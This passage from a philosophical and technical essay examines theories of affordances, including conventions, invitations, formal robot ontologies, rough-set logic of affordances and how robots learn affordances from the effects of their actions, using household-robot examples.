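Sepúlveda–Pedro himself objects that the account leaves out the subject. If affordances are just dispositions that match an agent's skills, a well-designed robot that exploits them would count as perceiving them. He thinks that only living things, which have needs and feelings, can find their surroundings meaningful. An apple is edible partly because our bodies need what is in it. This may be a good reason to deny that a robot has a mind, but a robot that never feels hunger can still record that apples nourish people.

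### Facts from a point of view

A different compromise accepts that there are facts about affordances but makes them relative to somebody's abilities. Malavolta e Silva, Carvalho and Ferreira (2025) apply it to science as a whole in *Ecological Perspectivism*. They regard affordances as real relations that can exist unperceived, but hold that what a thing affords depends on who is dealing with it and with what instruments. The same region of space can therefore contain different environments for different agents. In their view, scientists discover what nature affords to people with their skills and equipment.

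Their examples show that reality and human interests can both shape a classification. Chemists gave up caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, because nobody could identify it consistently by different methods. Pluto stopped being a planet because astronomers chose a definition that requires a planet to clear its orbit, and they could have chosen another. An affordance is stable only within limits, just as a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it only up to its elastic limit. For example, the floor of an aeroplane affords walking, but not during take-off.

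Other philosophers object that such facts, stated in full, are not perspectival. Anjan Chakravartty points out that if water behaves like a continuous fluid when waves pass through it, this is true from every point of view, including that of a chemist who models water as particles. Malavolta e Silva and colleagues answer that the full statement still partly reflects the human point of view, because the limits and circumstances it includes are the ones that matter to creatures like us.

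Chakravartty seems right that facts about affordances don't depend on who states them. "These stairs are climbable for a woman with 80 cm legs" is true no matter who says it, and a machine on wheels can store it. But his opponents seem right that our interests determine which of these facts we pick out, since nobody would have thought of sorting slopes and ledges this way except to serve creatures with legs. Malavolta e Silva and colleagues also recommend a test that engineers can adopt directly. Like other perspectival realists, they hold that scientists have better reason to believe in something when they can detect it in several independent ways. A robot that checked a doorway by sonar as well as camera would be less likely to report a glass door as open.

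### If affordances are only a modelling vocabulary

An engineer might take no side in this debate and treat "affords sitting" as a term in a model, keeping it only if it leads to good predictions. This policy affects the four objections very differently.

The charge of triviality mostly doesn't apply to the engineer, who isn't trying to explain how human vision works. But if designers may add a term for anything that people do, they can still account for every success after the fact. A vocabulary is informative only if each term has a test it could fail. "Affords sitting to the father" has one, since he may sit down and fall. "Affords a meaningful evening" has no such test until somebody says what would make it false.

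Engineers can treat misperception as ordinary error and measure its rate, but they cannot entirely ignore whether affordances are real. Someone has to compare the robot's answers with what happens when people sit, walk or drink, not just with what people expected to happen.

Interface theory gives almost no reason against basing a robot's ontology on affordances. Even if chairs and kettles are icons in a human interface, a robot that works with people has to use the same icons, and it doesn't matter to the woman's father whether anything beyond them resembles a chair. The theory's advice to choose categories by their use is still sound, but uses change, and categories that fit one goal perfectly may hide what the next goal requires, as in the example of the patches with 26 and 74 units.

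The proliferation of affordances is just as serious a problem for an engineer who has given up realism. A model can't contain every possible action, and without realism the engineer can't even hope to find the right list by studying the world more closely. Physical measurements can at most rule out actions that nobody could perform. For example, a ten-volume encyclopaedia can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, all equally easy physically, so measurements don't distinguish the order from volume one to volume ten from the rest.

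## Convention, culture and relevance

People shelve an encyclopaedia from volume one to volume ten because they look things up by number, which is a custom and not a fact about the shelf. Gibson's more elaborate example is the postbox, which affords posting letters only in a community with a postal system. If a country closed its postal service, people could still push envelopes into a postbox, but they could no longer send letters that way. The affordance would disappear without any change in the box, the person standing in front of it or the light between them.

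Gibson thought his theory already covered this case. He wrote that everyone over the age of six knows what a postbox is for and where the nearest one is, and that they apprehend this whether or not the box is in sight. He also called it a mistake to separate the cultural environment from the natural one, since people have to make artefacts out of natural substances. Postboxes are indeed made from natural substances, but that doesn't explain how a six-year-old learns that letters are collected and delivered. No light reaches the child from the sorting office or from a postbox round the corner.

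### What a thing is for

In *Canonical affordances in context*, the psychologist Alan Costall (2012) traces the trouble to Gibson's failure to distinguish affordances in general from canonical affordances, the established uses of things. A chair is for sitting on, even while somebody is standing on it to change a light bulb. This use is impersonal, in that "one sits on chairs", and normative, in that there are improper ways to use a chair. A newcomer usually has to find out the intended use rather than invent one.

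An agent that stored what each thing is for could tell a stool from an upturned bucket. Each list would be short, because most things have only one or two canonical uses. But somebody would have to supply these uses, or the agent would have to learn them from people.

Costall also uses the distinction to respond to two older criticisms of Gibson. John Shotter objected that Gibson's perceivers only find meanings that are already there, whereas the meaning of a thing often develops as people use it. Bill Noble objected that Gibson sometimes treated affordances as open-ended relations and sometimes as fixed properties of objects. Costall thinks both critics were right that Gibson was confused, but that they shared his confusion. A child playing with a stick discovers uses for it as they play, as Shotter described, but the use of a chair is fixed before the child encounters it.

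Gibson's critics pointed out that someone unfamiliar with postboxes couldn't discover their use just by looking at one. Costall agrees, and adds that the use of an artefact depends on a "constellation" of other objects, events and practices. A hammer, for example, needs nails, walls and perhaps pictures to hang. He describes how archaeology students from Copenhagen dug up the campsite of the Roskilde rock festival and found plenty of condoms and beer cans, a few food wrappers and a single hash pipe. They suggested that archaeologists a thousand years from now might conclude that these people drank much more than they ate. The students couldn't dig up the music, which was the reason all these things were in one field. Similarly, a robot that finds twenty borrowed chairs in the living room on the morning after a wake can detect the chairs but not the event that explains why they are there.

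### Affordances relative to a form of life

In *A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (2014), Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein define an affordance as a relation between an aspect of the "sociomaterial" environment and an ability available in a form of life. They take the phrase "form of life" from Wittgenstein and use it for the relatively stable ways of doing things that a species or a community has, so their definition includes custom. They reject the widespread assumption that affordances mainly concern movements such as walking and grasping.

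Van Dijk and Rietveld (2017), in *Foregrounding Sociomaterial Practice in Our Understanding of Affordances*, use the word "sociomaterial" to express their view that the social and physical sides of the environment can't be separated. They say that a hammer is heavy enough, and not just heavy, by a standard that comes from the practice of driving in nails. Practices also depend on physical things behaving regularly. Bruineberg, Chemero and Rietveld (2018), in *General ecological information supports engagement with affordances for ‘higher’ cognition*, quote Wittgenstein's remark that there would be no point in pricing cheese by weight if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason.

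This definition changes when an affordance begins and ends. The ability has to exist somewhere in the community, so the birth or death of one person hardly matters, but the end of a practice does. A postbox stops affording the posting of letters when the postal service closes, which seems right. But the attic stairs still afford climbing after the woman breaks her leg, as they do on Turvey's view. To understand what a particular person does, Bruineberg and colleagues look at that person's own abilities rather than the community's.

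It is less clear how large a form of life is. Bruineberg and colleagues attribute what a scholar can do in her office to her participation in the human form of life and in the practices of academics and MacBook users. A family that reserves one chair for the grandfather also has its own practice, which a next-door neighbor wouldn't know. The answer to "What does this afford people?" may therefore differ between households, and the definition doesn't determine which answer an agent should use.

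Edward Baggs took the most sweeping position, that all affordances are social, in a 2021 article he offered as the foundation for a Gibsonian social ontology. If so, an ontologist can't list steps and doorways first and add a separate class of social affordances later. Van Dijk and Rietveld give examples that support a view of this kind. People climb a staircase differently if it squeaks and they don't want to wake anybody, and they might judge differently whether they can carry something together if it were a coffin at a funeral.

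These examples show that custom and company affect how people climb and carry, but not that custom affects whether the woman can climb a 20 cm riser. She could climb it even if no one else were alive, and a cliff also affords falling to someone who lives alone. The claim that all affordances are social is therefore plausible for how people respond to affordances, but much less so for what is physically possible. An engineer has a practical reason to store customary responses and physical possibilities separately, because moving to another country changes a person's customs without changing their body.

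### Whether anyone can perceive a convention

Wilson, who defends the view that affordances are dispositions, thinks that Rietveld and Kiverstein aren't describing affordances. His argument in *Relational Theories of Affordances are Functional, Not Mechanistic (A Purple Peril)* (2016) starts from Gibson's central question, whether light contains information for perceiving affordances. A mug and a hand each structure the light that bounces off them, but light doesn't bounce off the relation between them, let alone off a relation between a postbox and the abilities of a community. Wilson concludes that nobody can perceive such relations, and that theories relying on them can describe what people are able to do but can't identify the parts and processes by which they do it.

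In *You Cannot Perceive a Relational Affordance (A Purple Peril)* (2018), Wilson adds a problem about learning. In a later version of Chemero's theory, organisms help create affordances by using abilities they already have. A child who can't yet ride a bicycle therefore has no affordance of riding to learn from. She must learn from something else, and Wilson says nobody has explained what that is.

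Rietveld and Kiverstein had already answered this point in a reply to the 2016 post. The ability to cycle is available in the child's community, so on their definition the bicycle affords riding before she can ride it, and experienced riders direct her attention to what she needs to notice. This answer works for any skill that somebody already has, but it doesn't explain how the first cyclist learned.

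Wilson's argument about light is too strong as it stands. Although the light has bounced only off the furniture and the floor, the horizon ratio can relate a seat to the observer's eye height because the eye is part of the same layout. But the grandfather's reserved chair may reflect exactly the same light as the chair next to it. The objection therefore fails for some bodily relations but holds for the customs that Rietveld and Kiverstein most wanted to include.

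Bruineberg and colleagues make the best case that customs can carry information. They define "general ecological information" as any regularity in a niche such that the occurrence of *x* makes *y* likely. In one example, a colleague makes coffee every morning and puts it in a thermos. The thermos then carries information about the coffee, even though it is occasionally empty because the colleague is ill. If it is empty for this reason on 11 of 220 working days, the thermos correctly indicates fresh coffee 95 per cent of the time. Lawful information is the special case in which *x* determines *y*, so *P*(*y* | *x*) is 1.

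Regularities of this kind can form chains. Someone in an Amsterdam flat with the curtains drawn can see from the kitchen clock that it is time to leave for the tram. The laws of optics connect the person's eye to the hands of the clock. Conventions connect the clock to the timetable, the timetable to the driver, and the driver to the tram. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that every conventional link can fail, and that the person must be connected by physical laws to something nearby, such as the clock, to use any of them.

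Wilson replied within weeks, in *General Ecological Information Does Not Support the Perception of Anything* (2018). He agrees that the regularities are real and useful, but objects that they hold between things in the world, such as a beer can and beer. The beer in a sealed can does not affect the light that reaches the eye, and the eye can detect only that light.

Wilson prefers an account that his collaborator Sabrina Golonka published in 2015. On this account, a pattern in the light specifies the can by law, and people learn to use that pattern in two ways. Their use is law-based when they organise their behaviour around the thing that caused the pattern, as when they reach for the can. It is conventional when they organise their behaviour around something that a convention links to the pattern, as when they choose this can over another because they want beer. Wilson and Golonka reserve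 the word "affordance" for the law-based use. They also hold that law-based use can guide a movement from start to finish, while conventional use can only select the movement's target.

That last claim seems wrong, because what people expect a container to hold affects how they lift it as well as whether they do. Someone who picks up an empty milk carton believing it is full will jerk it into the air. But the underlying division is useful to an engineer. A camera can locate the can, and a separate record can hold the probability that cans of this kind contain beer, and where they do. The drawback is that "affordance", in Wilson and Golonka's sense, covers pushing an envelope through a slot but not posting a letter, so an ontology made up only of affordances would leave out much of what people do with artefacts.

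In *Higher order affordances* (2024), Stoffregen and Jeffrey Wagman argue that most affordances emerge from relations among other affordances, and that laws specify all affordances, including those that people usually explain by convention. The light reflected from a postbox specifies that a letter will go in, but the affordances of the postal system are specified only by patterns that extend over longer periods, more places and dealings with other people. On this view, Costall's stranger fails because he has looked at too little for too short a time.

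A stranger could learn a lot by following letters for a year, but even if every one arrived, the next might not. A law that holds only while postal workers do their jobs looks very much like Bruineberg's kind of regularity. If there is also no limit on how long a pattern may last, Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge of triviality applies again, because a psychologist can always appeal to a longer pattern. *Usage, Coordination, and the Modality of Ecological Information* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute among ecological psychologists, in which supporters of a usage-based account deny that specification requires a law.

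### Affordances that invite

Rietveld and Kiverstein counter that Wilson and Golonka take people's tasks for granted. In one of Golonka's examples, a person steers around a pole with a stop sign on it. Rietveld and Kiverstein point out that someone in a tank wouldn't care about the pole. A psychologist who begins with the task of avoiding the pole has assumed that hitting it matters, and so hasn't explained why people care about one thing in a situation and not another.

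Wilson falls back on his view that an organism complements only a few affordances at a time, so someone out walking steps over a rock instead of throwing it. He adds that Rietveld and Kiverstein can't do better, because people can't select the relevant affordances from a set they can't detect. The first point explains why the walker steps over the rock, but not why she went for a walk. The second has some force, but it applies only to affordances that people really can't detect.

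The same gap appears in the theory of general ecological information. Rob Withagen and John van der Kamp asked how a regularity could determine what a person perceives when most things are regularly connected with several others. A fridge, for example, is likely to contain milk as well as beer. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that nothing in the regularity favours the beer. In their view, a person is "selectively open" to some affordances, and which ones depends on the person as well as the fridge.

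The affordances that a person is open to in this way are invitations. In *Affordances can invite behavior* (2012), Withagen and others argued that invitations depend on several aspects of the relationship between an animal and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues, who call invitations solicitations, describe an academic writing a paper at her desk. She could water the plants, rearrange her books or go home early, but if all goes well, only the keyboard, the screen, her coffee and a few papers draw her to act. When she goes to the library, she whispers and silences her phone.

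An invitation can change while the affordance stays the same. Maiese (2021), in *Enactivism, the Field of Affordances, and Mental Disorder*, connects what draws people to act with their goals, concerns and social setting. Rietveld and Kiverstein cite research in which deep brain stimulation changed the behaviour and experience of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. For example, a locked front door affords checking to anyone, but a person with the disorder may feel drawn to check it ten times before treatment and only once afterwards.

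"Selective openness" mostly names what needs explaining. Bruineberg and colleagues add that the brain and body prepare for several actions at once, that these preparations constrain one another, and that skilled people tend towards a better "grip" on their situation. This could explain how a person settles on one action. It says less about why a better grip, for this person, means finishing the paper instead of going home to a sick child. (In reinforcement learning, programmers can sidestep the question by writing the purpose in as an intent.)

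Withagen (2023) argues in *The Field of Invitations* that affordances help to show whether behaviour is adaptive or appropriate, but that understanding some behaviour also requires invitations. A household robot can use both concepts. If the woman's father always sits in the armchair by the window, the robot can predict that he will go there because the chair invites him, but it must work out from the chair's affordances whether the chair will hold him today.

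Affordances and invitations together still don't determine what matters to people. A packet of cigarettes may strongly invite someone who has asked the family to hide it, and a robot that acted on invitations might fetch it. To avoid this, the robot would have to represent what people would want on reflection, which can differ from both what they can do and what they feel drawn to do.

### A ring, a grave, a borrowed book and a promise

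*Just What is Social Ontology?* treats ontology as an inventory of what "genuinely and nonredundantly exists" and asks whether social phenomena belong in it. The article argues that they do, and criticises the philosopher John Searle for a theory of social reality that turns out to concern only knowledge. The word "nonredundantly" suggests a test for affordances. If the actions a wedding ring makes possible captured everything that matters about it, an agent that listed those actions would not need a separate entry for the marriage.

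A plain gold ring affords wearing, pawning and melting down. It also has a canonical affordance, since people wear such rings to show that they are married. A jeweller's copy of the same size and weight would afford all of this equally well, but few widows would exchange the ring their husband gave them for the copy. The list of actions leaves out which ring this is and where it came from. If a robot lost a widow's ring down the sink and ordered an identical one, she could do everything with the new ring that she could do with the old one, but she would still have lost the ring her husband gave her. A defender of affordances could answer that only the original affords wearing the ring he gave her, but this answer puts the ring's history into the description of the action, and the same method could turn any fact into an affordance.

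A grave affords visiting, tending and laying flowers, and a low, flat tomb affords sitting. Defining affordances relative to a form of life works better here than for the ring, because a community's usual behaviour in a cemetery distinguishes a tomb from a garden bench. But much of a grave's importance lies in what people refrain from doing, such as sitting on it or building over it, and a list of possible actions doesn't mark these as wrong. Many people also think they owe respect to the person buried there, who no longer has any abilities for an affordance to be relative to. If graves mattered only for the sake of the mourners, a grave that nobody visits wouldn't matter, and many people would deny that.

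A book that a neighbour has lent affords reading, propping up a table and selling, just as it would if the borrower owned it. Van Dijk and Rietveld describe a similar case on a train, where a fellow passenger's bottle of water affords drinking although drinking from it would be highly inappropriate. They thus recognise that the possible and the permitted can differ, and they explain the difference by the surrounding practice. Logicians use separate symbols for the two ideas. Let ◇*r* mean that the borrower can return the book, and *Or* that she ought to. If people are obliged to do only what they can, then

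$$Or \rightarrow \Diamond r$$

but the reverse doesn't follow, since she can also keep the book or sell it. If affordances concern only what one can do, as Stoffregen insisted against Turvey, an ontology containing nothing else can't express the borrower's obligation.

The obligation to return a borrowed book cannot be fully restated as a set of consequences. Keeping the book affords losing the neighbour's trust, and returning it affords borrowing another. These consequences cover most loans and would make a robot behave well most of the time. But if the neighbour forgets about the loan, the borrower could keep the book without losing the neighbour's trust, and it would still belong to the neighbour.

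A promise looks like the hardest case because it isn't a physical thing, but it does change what people can do. Suppose the woman has promised to drive her father to the hospital on Tuesday. Her words took a few seconds and left no visible change in the house. Her father can now remind her of the promise, rely on it instead of booking a taxi, or release her from it. She can now keep or break her word, which she couldn't do before she gave it. These possibilities exist only among people who have the practice of promising, as Rietveld and Kiverstein's definition implies.

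The possibilities still don't include her reason for keeping the promise. She can keep it or break it, and breaking it may be easier. On Tuesday the car can be used for a trip to the shops just as well as for a trip to the hospital. So a robot that manages the family's calendar would need to record who promised what to whom, and treat a promise as a reason to keep the car free.

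## Formal ontologies of affordances for robots

A robot can act on a recorded promise only if a program, called a reasoner, can work out what follows from the record. Engineers give the reasoner rules by writing axioms into the robot's formal ontology, which are statements that hold for every member of a class. Suppose one axiom is that every promise of a lift needs a car for the whole journey. The reasoner can then infer from the woman's entry for Tuesday that the hospital trip needs the car. If another axiom limits a car to one trip at a time, the reasoner can also detect that a booking for the same morning contradicts the promise.

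Several groups have used the same method to let robots reason about affordances, and most start from Turvey's theory that affordances are dispositions.

### Dispositions, roles and tasks

*A Formal Model of Affordances for Flexible Robotic Task Execution* (Beßler, Porzel and colleagues, 2020) describes an ontology for household robots that have to improvise, as people do when they run out of coffee filters and try a sieve or a paper towel. If a robot represents only kinds of object, it can search for a lid to cover a pot, but it cannot continue if there isn't one. Beßler and colleagues want it to search for anything that could cover the pot.

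They build on DOLCE Ultra Light, a foundational ontology, which is a ready-made set of very general classes, such as objects, qualities and events, that engineers extend for their own subject. DOLCE Ultra Light separates things in the world from the descriptions that agents apply to them. For example, a cup leaving someone's hand and landing on the floor is one event, but an observer can describe it as dropping or as throwing.

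Beßler and colleagues define a disposition as a property of an object that can enable an agent to perform a task, and an affordance as the description of a disposition. What Gibson called an affordance is therefore closer to their "disposition", which is there whether or not anyone uses it. Their axioms include the following:

- Every disposition belongs to exactly one object, and exactly one affordance describes it.
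- Every affordance defines exactly one task.
- Every affordance defines one role for the bearer, which is the object that has the disposition, and one for the trigger, which is the object it has to meet.

When someone eats an apple, eating is the task, the apple is the bearer, and the eater is the trigger. A dirty fork bears a disposition to be cleaned, with the dishwasher as a possible trigger, and the dishwasher bears a disposition to clean, with the fork as the trigger. A program can therefore start from either object and look for the other. Ortmann and Kuhn had earlier modelled an affordance as a quality of a single object. Beßler and colleagues object that this model provides no way to ask what to use the object with.

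The dispositions fall into a few broad types. An object with a Blockage disposition can act as a barrier, and one with a Containment disposition can act as a container. Connectivity includes the dispositions of hooks and supports, and Alteration includes those of tools that change a quality of something else. Each Alteration entry also needs a target value, such as "clean" for the dishwasher.

### Finding a lid

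To test whether two objects go together, the program takes a disposition of each, *d*<sub>1</sub> of object *o*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> of object *o*<sub>2</sub>. It provisionally adds three statements to the knowledge base:

$$\text{task}(d_1)=\text{task}(d_2),\qquad o_2\ \text{fills}\ \text{trigger}(d_1),\qquad o_1\ \text{fills}\ \text{trigger}(d_2)$$

The objects match unless the statements contradict the axioms. For example, a pot's disposition to be covered and a plate's disposition to cover share a task, so the pot and the plate match unless an axiom excludes one of them from its role.

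The program therefore pairs objects with matching dispositions by default. For example, a cookie cutter can shape dough but not a block of wood. If the ontology gives both the cutter and the wood dispositions for shaping, the program will pair them unless somebody has restricted the cutter to a class of soft things and declared that wood isn't in that class.

Engineers test an ontology with competency questions, which a program should be able to answer using the ontology. The table lists the four kinds that Beßler and colleagues use, with their examples.

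| Question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can serve this purpose? | Bringing a substance to a set temperature | A refrigerator or a hot plate |
| What is this good for? | A dishwasher | Putting things in; possibly also moving it |
| What does this work with? | A refrigerator, for cooling | Pancake mix, but not a stove |
| What can't serve this purpose? | Covering a pot by hand | Any kind of thing that a hand can't move |

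The reasoner can prove that every dishwasher can hold things, but not that every dishwasher can be moved. To prove the first claim, it defines a class of dishwashers that can't hold things and shows that this class must be empty. It can't show this for the class of dishwashers that nobody can move, so the second claim remains open. The reasoner doesn't assume that the knowledge base is complete, so it treats a missing entry as unknown rather than as a "no". This distinction is useful for a robot, which can skip actions known to be impossible and test those whose possibility is unknown.

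Suppose the kitchen contains a pot without a lid, a dinner plate, a cup, a spatula and a refrigerator, and that the ontology gives the last four a Blockage disposition (the refrigerator can block a doorway). The robot first queries for everything that can block access to a container, which returns all four. It then queries for the ones a hand can't move, which eliminates the refrigerator. The reasoner can't narrow the list further because it has no information about the shapes of the remaining three.

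The robot therefore tries each of them in a physics simulation, which places the candidate on the pot, sends a pellet towards the inside, and runs for a few seconds. The candidate passes if the pellet isn't in the pot at the end. If the pot is 20 cm across, an 8 cm cup should drop in, and a 26 cm plate should rest on the rim and keep the pellet out. The spatula lies across the opening and leaves gaps. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so Beßler and colleagues use the ontology to shorten the list first.

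One pellet is a weak test, because if the spatula covers half of the opening and the pellet lands at random, the spatula passes half the time. With ten pellets it would pass about once in a thousand times. The more serious limitation is that somebody decided covering a pot means keeping pellets out. The serving dish that belonged to the woman's grandmother passes the test, and so does a plastic plate that would melt over boiling soup.

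### One person or anyone

A match depends only on the objects. Beßler and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show that any agent can use the objects together, and they leave agents' capabilities to later work. The search for a lid represents the user's body only by a class called HumanoidHand. The robot's gripper and the father's hand could both belong to this class, even if only one of them could lift a cast-iron lid.

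Later ontologies do include capabilities. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) presents one such ontology and evaluates it by putting competency questions to four different robots. The capability entries in these ontologies help determine a robot's affordances, but not what the people in the house can do.

An engineer has to decide whether an affordance should refer to a particular person. Toyoshima and Barton, in *Linking Image Schemas with Affordances*, discuss a gap in which a man called John can hide. If the gap's affordance is to contain John in particular, it disappears when John dies, although nothing has happened to the gap. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change. Toyoshima and Barton think that an affordance to contain anything of a suitable size is often more relevant, because it remains after John dies.

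Toyoshima, Barton and Ethier (2022), in *Affordances and their ontological core*, similarly distinguish two kinds of "core affordance". A specific core affordance pairs with the effectivity of one agent, while a general one requires an action by some member of a definite class of agents. Toyoshima et al. propose to formalise other theories of affordances in terms of these two kinds.

A household robot needs both specific and general affordances. When the woman asks for something from the attic, the robot needs the specific affordance, because whether she can climb the stairs depends on her leg. When twelve guests come to dinner, the robot has no records for most of them, so it has to rely on general affordances. Somebody has to choose the class of people that each general affordance covers. "Adults can climb these stairs" is easy to apply but false of some adults. "People who can step up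 20 cm can climb these stairs" is nearly always true, but to apply it the robot has to find out who can step up 20 cm.

### Image schemas

Image schemas may justify the broad types of disposition, such as containment and support, better than an engineer's preference does. In cognitive linguistics, an image schema is a mental pattern that people abstract from repeated bodily experience, probably in infancy. Containment, for example, consists of an inside, an outside and a border between them. Other image schemas are support, path (movement from one point to another) and link. People combine them, so the idea of a vehicle may join path with support.

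Antony Galton connected image schemas with affordances by observing that to be a container is to afford containment. Toyoshima and Barton agree that the two are closely related but deny that they are identical, because a saucepan's affordance of holding soup belongs to the saucepan, while the schema of containment is in somebody's mind. They propose that most image schemas are about whole classes of general affordances, and suggest that an infant may start with single cases, such as being inside a particular house. They leave open whether every schema fits this account. The schema of a thing, for example, may just be about material objects.

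Image schemas are attractive for robots that work with people because they provide a short vocabulary based on human experience of bodies and spaces. Beßler and colleagues compare their list of dispositions with image schemas and expect that an exhaustive list is possible. This would help with selection, because an engineer could start from about a dozen patterns instead of every possible action. But the patterns are very general. A drawer, a bathtub and a grave all contain things, and the robot has to treat them differently.

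### When the records can't tell people apart

*Towards a logic of affordances* addresses the problem of incomplete records. It treats an affordance φ as a set of triples (*a*, *o*, *e*), each consisting of an actor, an object and an environment in which the action is possible. Each actor, object and environment has a row of recorded properties. In one example, two basketball players are both 181 cm tall and have professional agility, but only one can dunk. The records omit a relevant property, such as a knee injury.

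Let [*a*] be the set of all actors whose recorded properties are the same as *a*'s, and define [*o*] and [*e*] in the same way. Two further sets of triples then express what the records support:

$$\underline{\varphi}=\{(a,o,e):[a]\times[o]\times[e]\subseteq\varphi\}$$

$$\overline{\varphi}=\{(a,o,e):([a]\times[o]\times[e])\cap\varphi\neq\emptyset\}$$

A triple is in the first set, the lower approximation, if everyone with that record can perform the action with every such object in every such environment. It is in the second, the upper approximation, if someone can in at least one case. This technique comes from rough set theory, which the Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak founded.

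Suppose the robot has recorded that the woman and her sister both have 80 cm legs and good balance, but not that the woman's leg is broken. The sister can climb the attic stairs, but the woman can't. For both of them, climbing is in the upper approximation but not the lower one, so the robot should conclude only that each may be able to climb. It can also infer that its records lack a relevant property, which is a good reason to ask.

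*Towards a logic of affordances* also defines operators for questions about groups. The robot can use the possibility operator to find the rooms where at least one family member can sit on at least one chair, and the sufficiency operator to find the rooms where every family member can sit on every chair. Someone arranging a house for an ageing parent probably needs the sufficiency operator.

The paper favours upper approximations because lower ones can give absurd results for groups. In its example, the group is every cat with the same record as a cat called Koka, except Koka. No cat is certainly in this group, because the records can't distinguish any of its members from Koka, who is outside it. The lower approximation is therefore empty, and it is trivially true that all its members can chase every fish everywhere. This is a fair objection to approximating groups in that way. But a robot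 deciding whether to send someone up a staircase needs the lower approximation of the affordance itself, because the upper one counts a person as able to climb it if anyone with the same record can.

Neither approximation involves degrees. "Possibly" means the same whether one or ninety-nine out of a hundred people with that record can climb the stairs, so the scheme loses the probabilities that Franchak and Adolph measured. The paper also leaves a full system of logic for future work.

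### Affordances that involve a second agent

The cases so far involve one agent acting on one or two objects. Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou (2026), in *Agent-Exploitation Affordances*, add cases in which an agent gets something done through another agent. They object that Beßler's model omits the agent and that an earlier model by Toyoshima and Barton pairs things only one to one. They follow Chemero in treating an affordance as a relation between an agent and something else.

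That something can be a single object, such as a mug that the agent can grasp, or a pair of objects with complementary dispositions, such as a knife and a tomato. Dussard and colleagues add a new case, a pair made up of an object and another agent. In their example, a person can cut a tomato but PR2, a research robot, may not be able to. The person is the trigger in the pair and the tomato is the bearer. If the robot can talk to the person, the ontology records that the robot has the affordance of cutting the tomato through this pair.

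These pairs can be nested. In a longer example, one agent can pick up a dirty knife and another can operate the dishwasher. They can work together, or a third agent that touches neither object can tell each of them what to do. A request can also pass through an intermediary, such as a translator. The scheme doesn't cover two people carrying a heavy table, because they have to act on the same object at the same time. Dussard and colleagues plan to test their patterns on robots.

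The number of routes grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose five agents, including the robot, can all talk to one another, and only one of them, a person, can start the dishwasher. The robot can ask that person directly or pass the request through any of the other three in any order, which gives 1 + 3 + 6 + 6 = 16 chains. The patterns do not favour the direct request, though it is the obvious choice.

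A robot that can ask for help is much more useful than one that can't. But the patterns represent the person in much the same way as the knife, as something with dispositions that the robot can use. The entry for the father includes his ability to lift a dishwasher and to understand speech, but an engineer would have to add separately whether he is asleep, has already refused or ought not to lift anything after an operation.

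### What people put in by hand

In all these systems, human relevance comes mainly from the people who write the entries. Beßler and colleagues chose covering and cleaning as tasks, barrier and container as roles, and a boundary between clean and dirty. One example in *Towards a logic of affordances* is a yes-or-no property of playgrounds, "adapted for playing basketball", which already assumes the concept of basketball. A reasoner can apply these choices consistently to thousands of objects, but it can't add a task, role or distinction that people left out.

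Small omissions in a formal ontology can change what a robot infers. Several of the queries that Beßler and colleagues give are limited to designed artefacts, so a robot looking for something to knock in a tack would never consider a stone. Their dishwasher example has the opposite problem, because the axiom that defines dirty cutlery requires the thing to be dirty but not to be cutlery. Human readers know what the axiom is supposed to mean, but a reasoner applies it as written, so it would classify a muddy dog as dirty cutlery and infer that the dishwasher can clean it.

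*Foundational ontologies in action*, the introduction to a journal issue on modelling everyday situations, reports that engineers could start from the same foundational ontology, work on the same topic and still produce models that contradict each other. It attributes this partly to a lack of step-by-step guidance. Two robots in one house could therefore classify a cracked chair differently, one as a seat and the other not, even though both use DOLCE.

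Larger ontologies fill some of the gaps. Beßler, Porzel and colleagues (2021) presented one for everyday activities such as cooking and cleaning. *Extracting Semantics* calls manual construction a bottleneck and describes a preliminary method for automating it. The method, guided by a language model, fills an ontology from the standard file describing a robot's parts and joints. It relies on the manufacturer having already written that file, and no such file exists for the woman's father.

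Unlike a bare list of affordances, a formal ontology can include other things. An engineer can add a class for promises, a relation for ownership and an axiom that borrowed books go back to their owners. De Giorgis (2026), in the call for papers for a December workshop on robot ontologies, still lists how to represent norms and cultural expectations as a research topic. General rules about property might go into an ontology that every household robot shares, but that ontology can't include one family's rule that only the grandfather sits in the armchair. Somebody in the house has to tell the robot that rule, or the robot has to learn it from where people sit.

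## How robots learn affordances

Robots can learn affordances by acting on objects themselves or by watching people. By pushing furniture, a robot finds out what the furniture affords the robot. Watching where people sit gives it evidence about what the furniture affords people, but engineers have to adapt that evidence before a machine with wheels and a gripper can act on it. Recent systems mix the two kinds of evidence, so it isn't always obvious whose affordances they predict.

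### Categories from effects

Şahin and colleagues designed their format, which links each effect to a pair of entity and behaviour, for a robot that collects its own examples. They don't count a single record as an affordance, because a record of lifting one can doesn't predict whether the robot can lift another. The robot has to merge records into a rule that covers new cases. If it has lifted a black can and a blue one, it can ignore the colour and expect to lift a green one. If it gets the same effect with either hand, it can merge those behaviours too. It can also merge pairs of entity and behaviour, since walking across a road and swimming across a river both get it to the other side.

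When a robot groups objects by how they respond to its actions, it forms categories that nobody defined in advance. For example, the kitchen robot could give six objects the same gentle push, measure how far each one moves, and group them by distance.

| Thing pushed | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Rubber ball | 90 cm |
| Tin of beans on its side | 75 cm |
| Orange | 60 cm |
| Box of tea | 5 cm |
| Tin of beans standing up | 4 cm |
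| Bag of sugar | 3 cm |

The distances fall into two groups with a wide gap between them, which we might label "rolls away" and "stays put". The robot then looks for something the first three things had in common before the push, such as a curved surface facing the gripper, and predicts that a jar lying on its side will roll too. This category does not correspond to any noun, because the same tin of beans can belong to it or not, depending on the tin's position.

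The robot still has to decide which effects count as the same. Şahin and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem. In camera images, lifting a blue can appears as a blue blob rising and lifting a red can as a red blob rising, so the robot can't group the two cans together until it treats those effects as equivalent. *Unsupervised Learning of Basic Object Affordances from Object Properties* automates part of this decision with an algorithm that clusters the measured effects into classes, then trains a classifier to predict the class from an object's appearance before the interaction.

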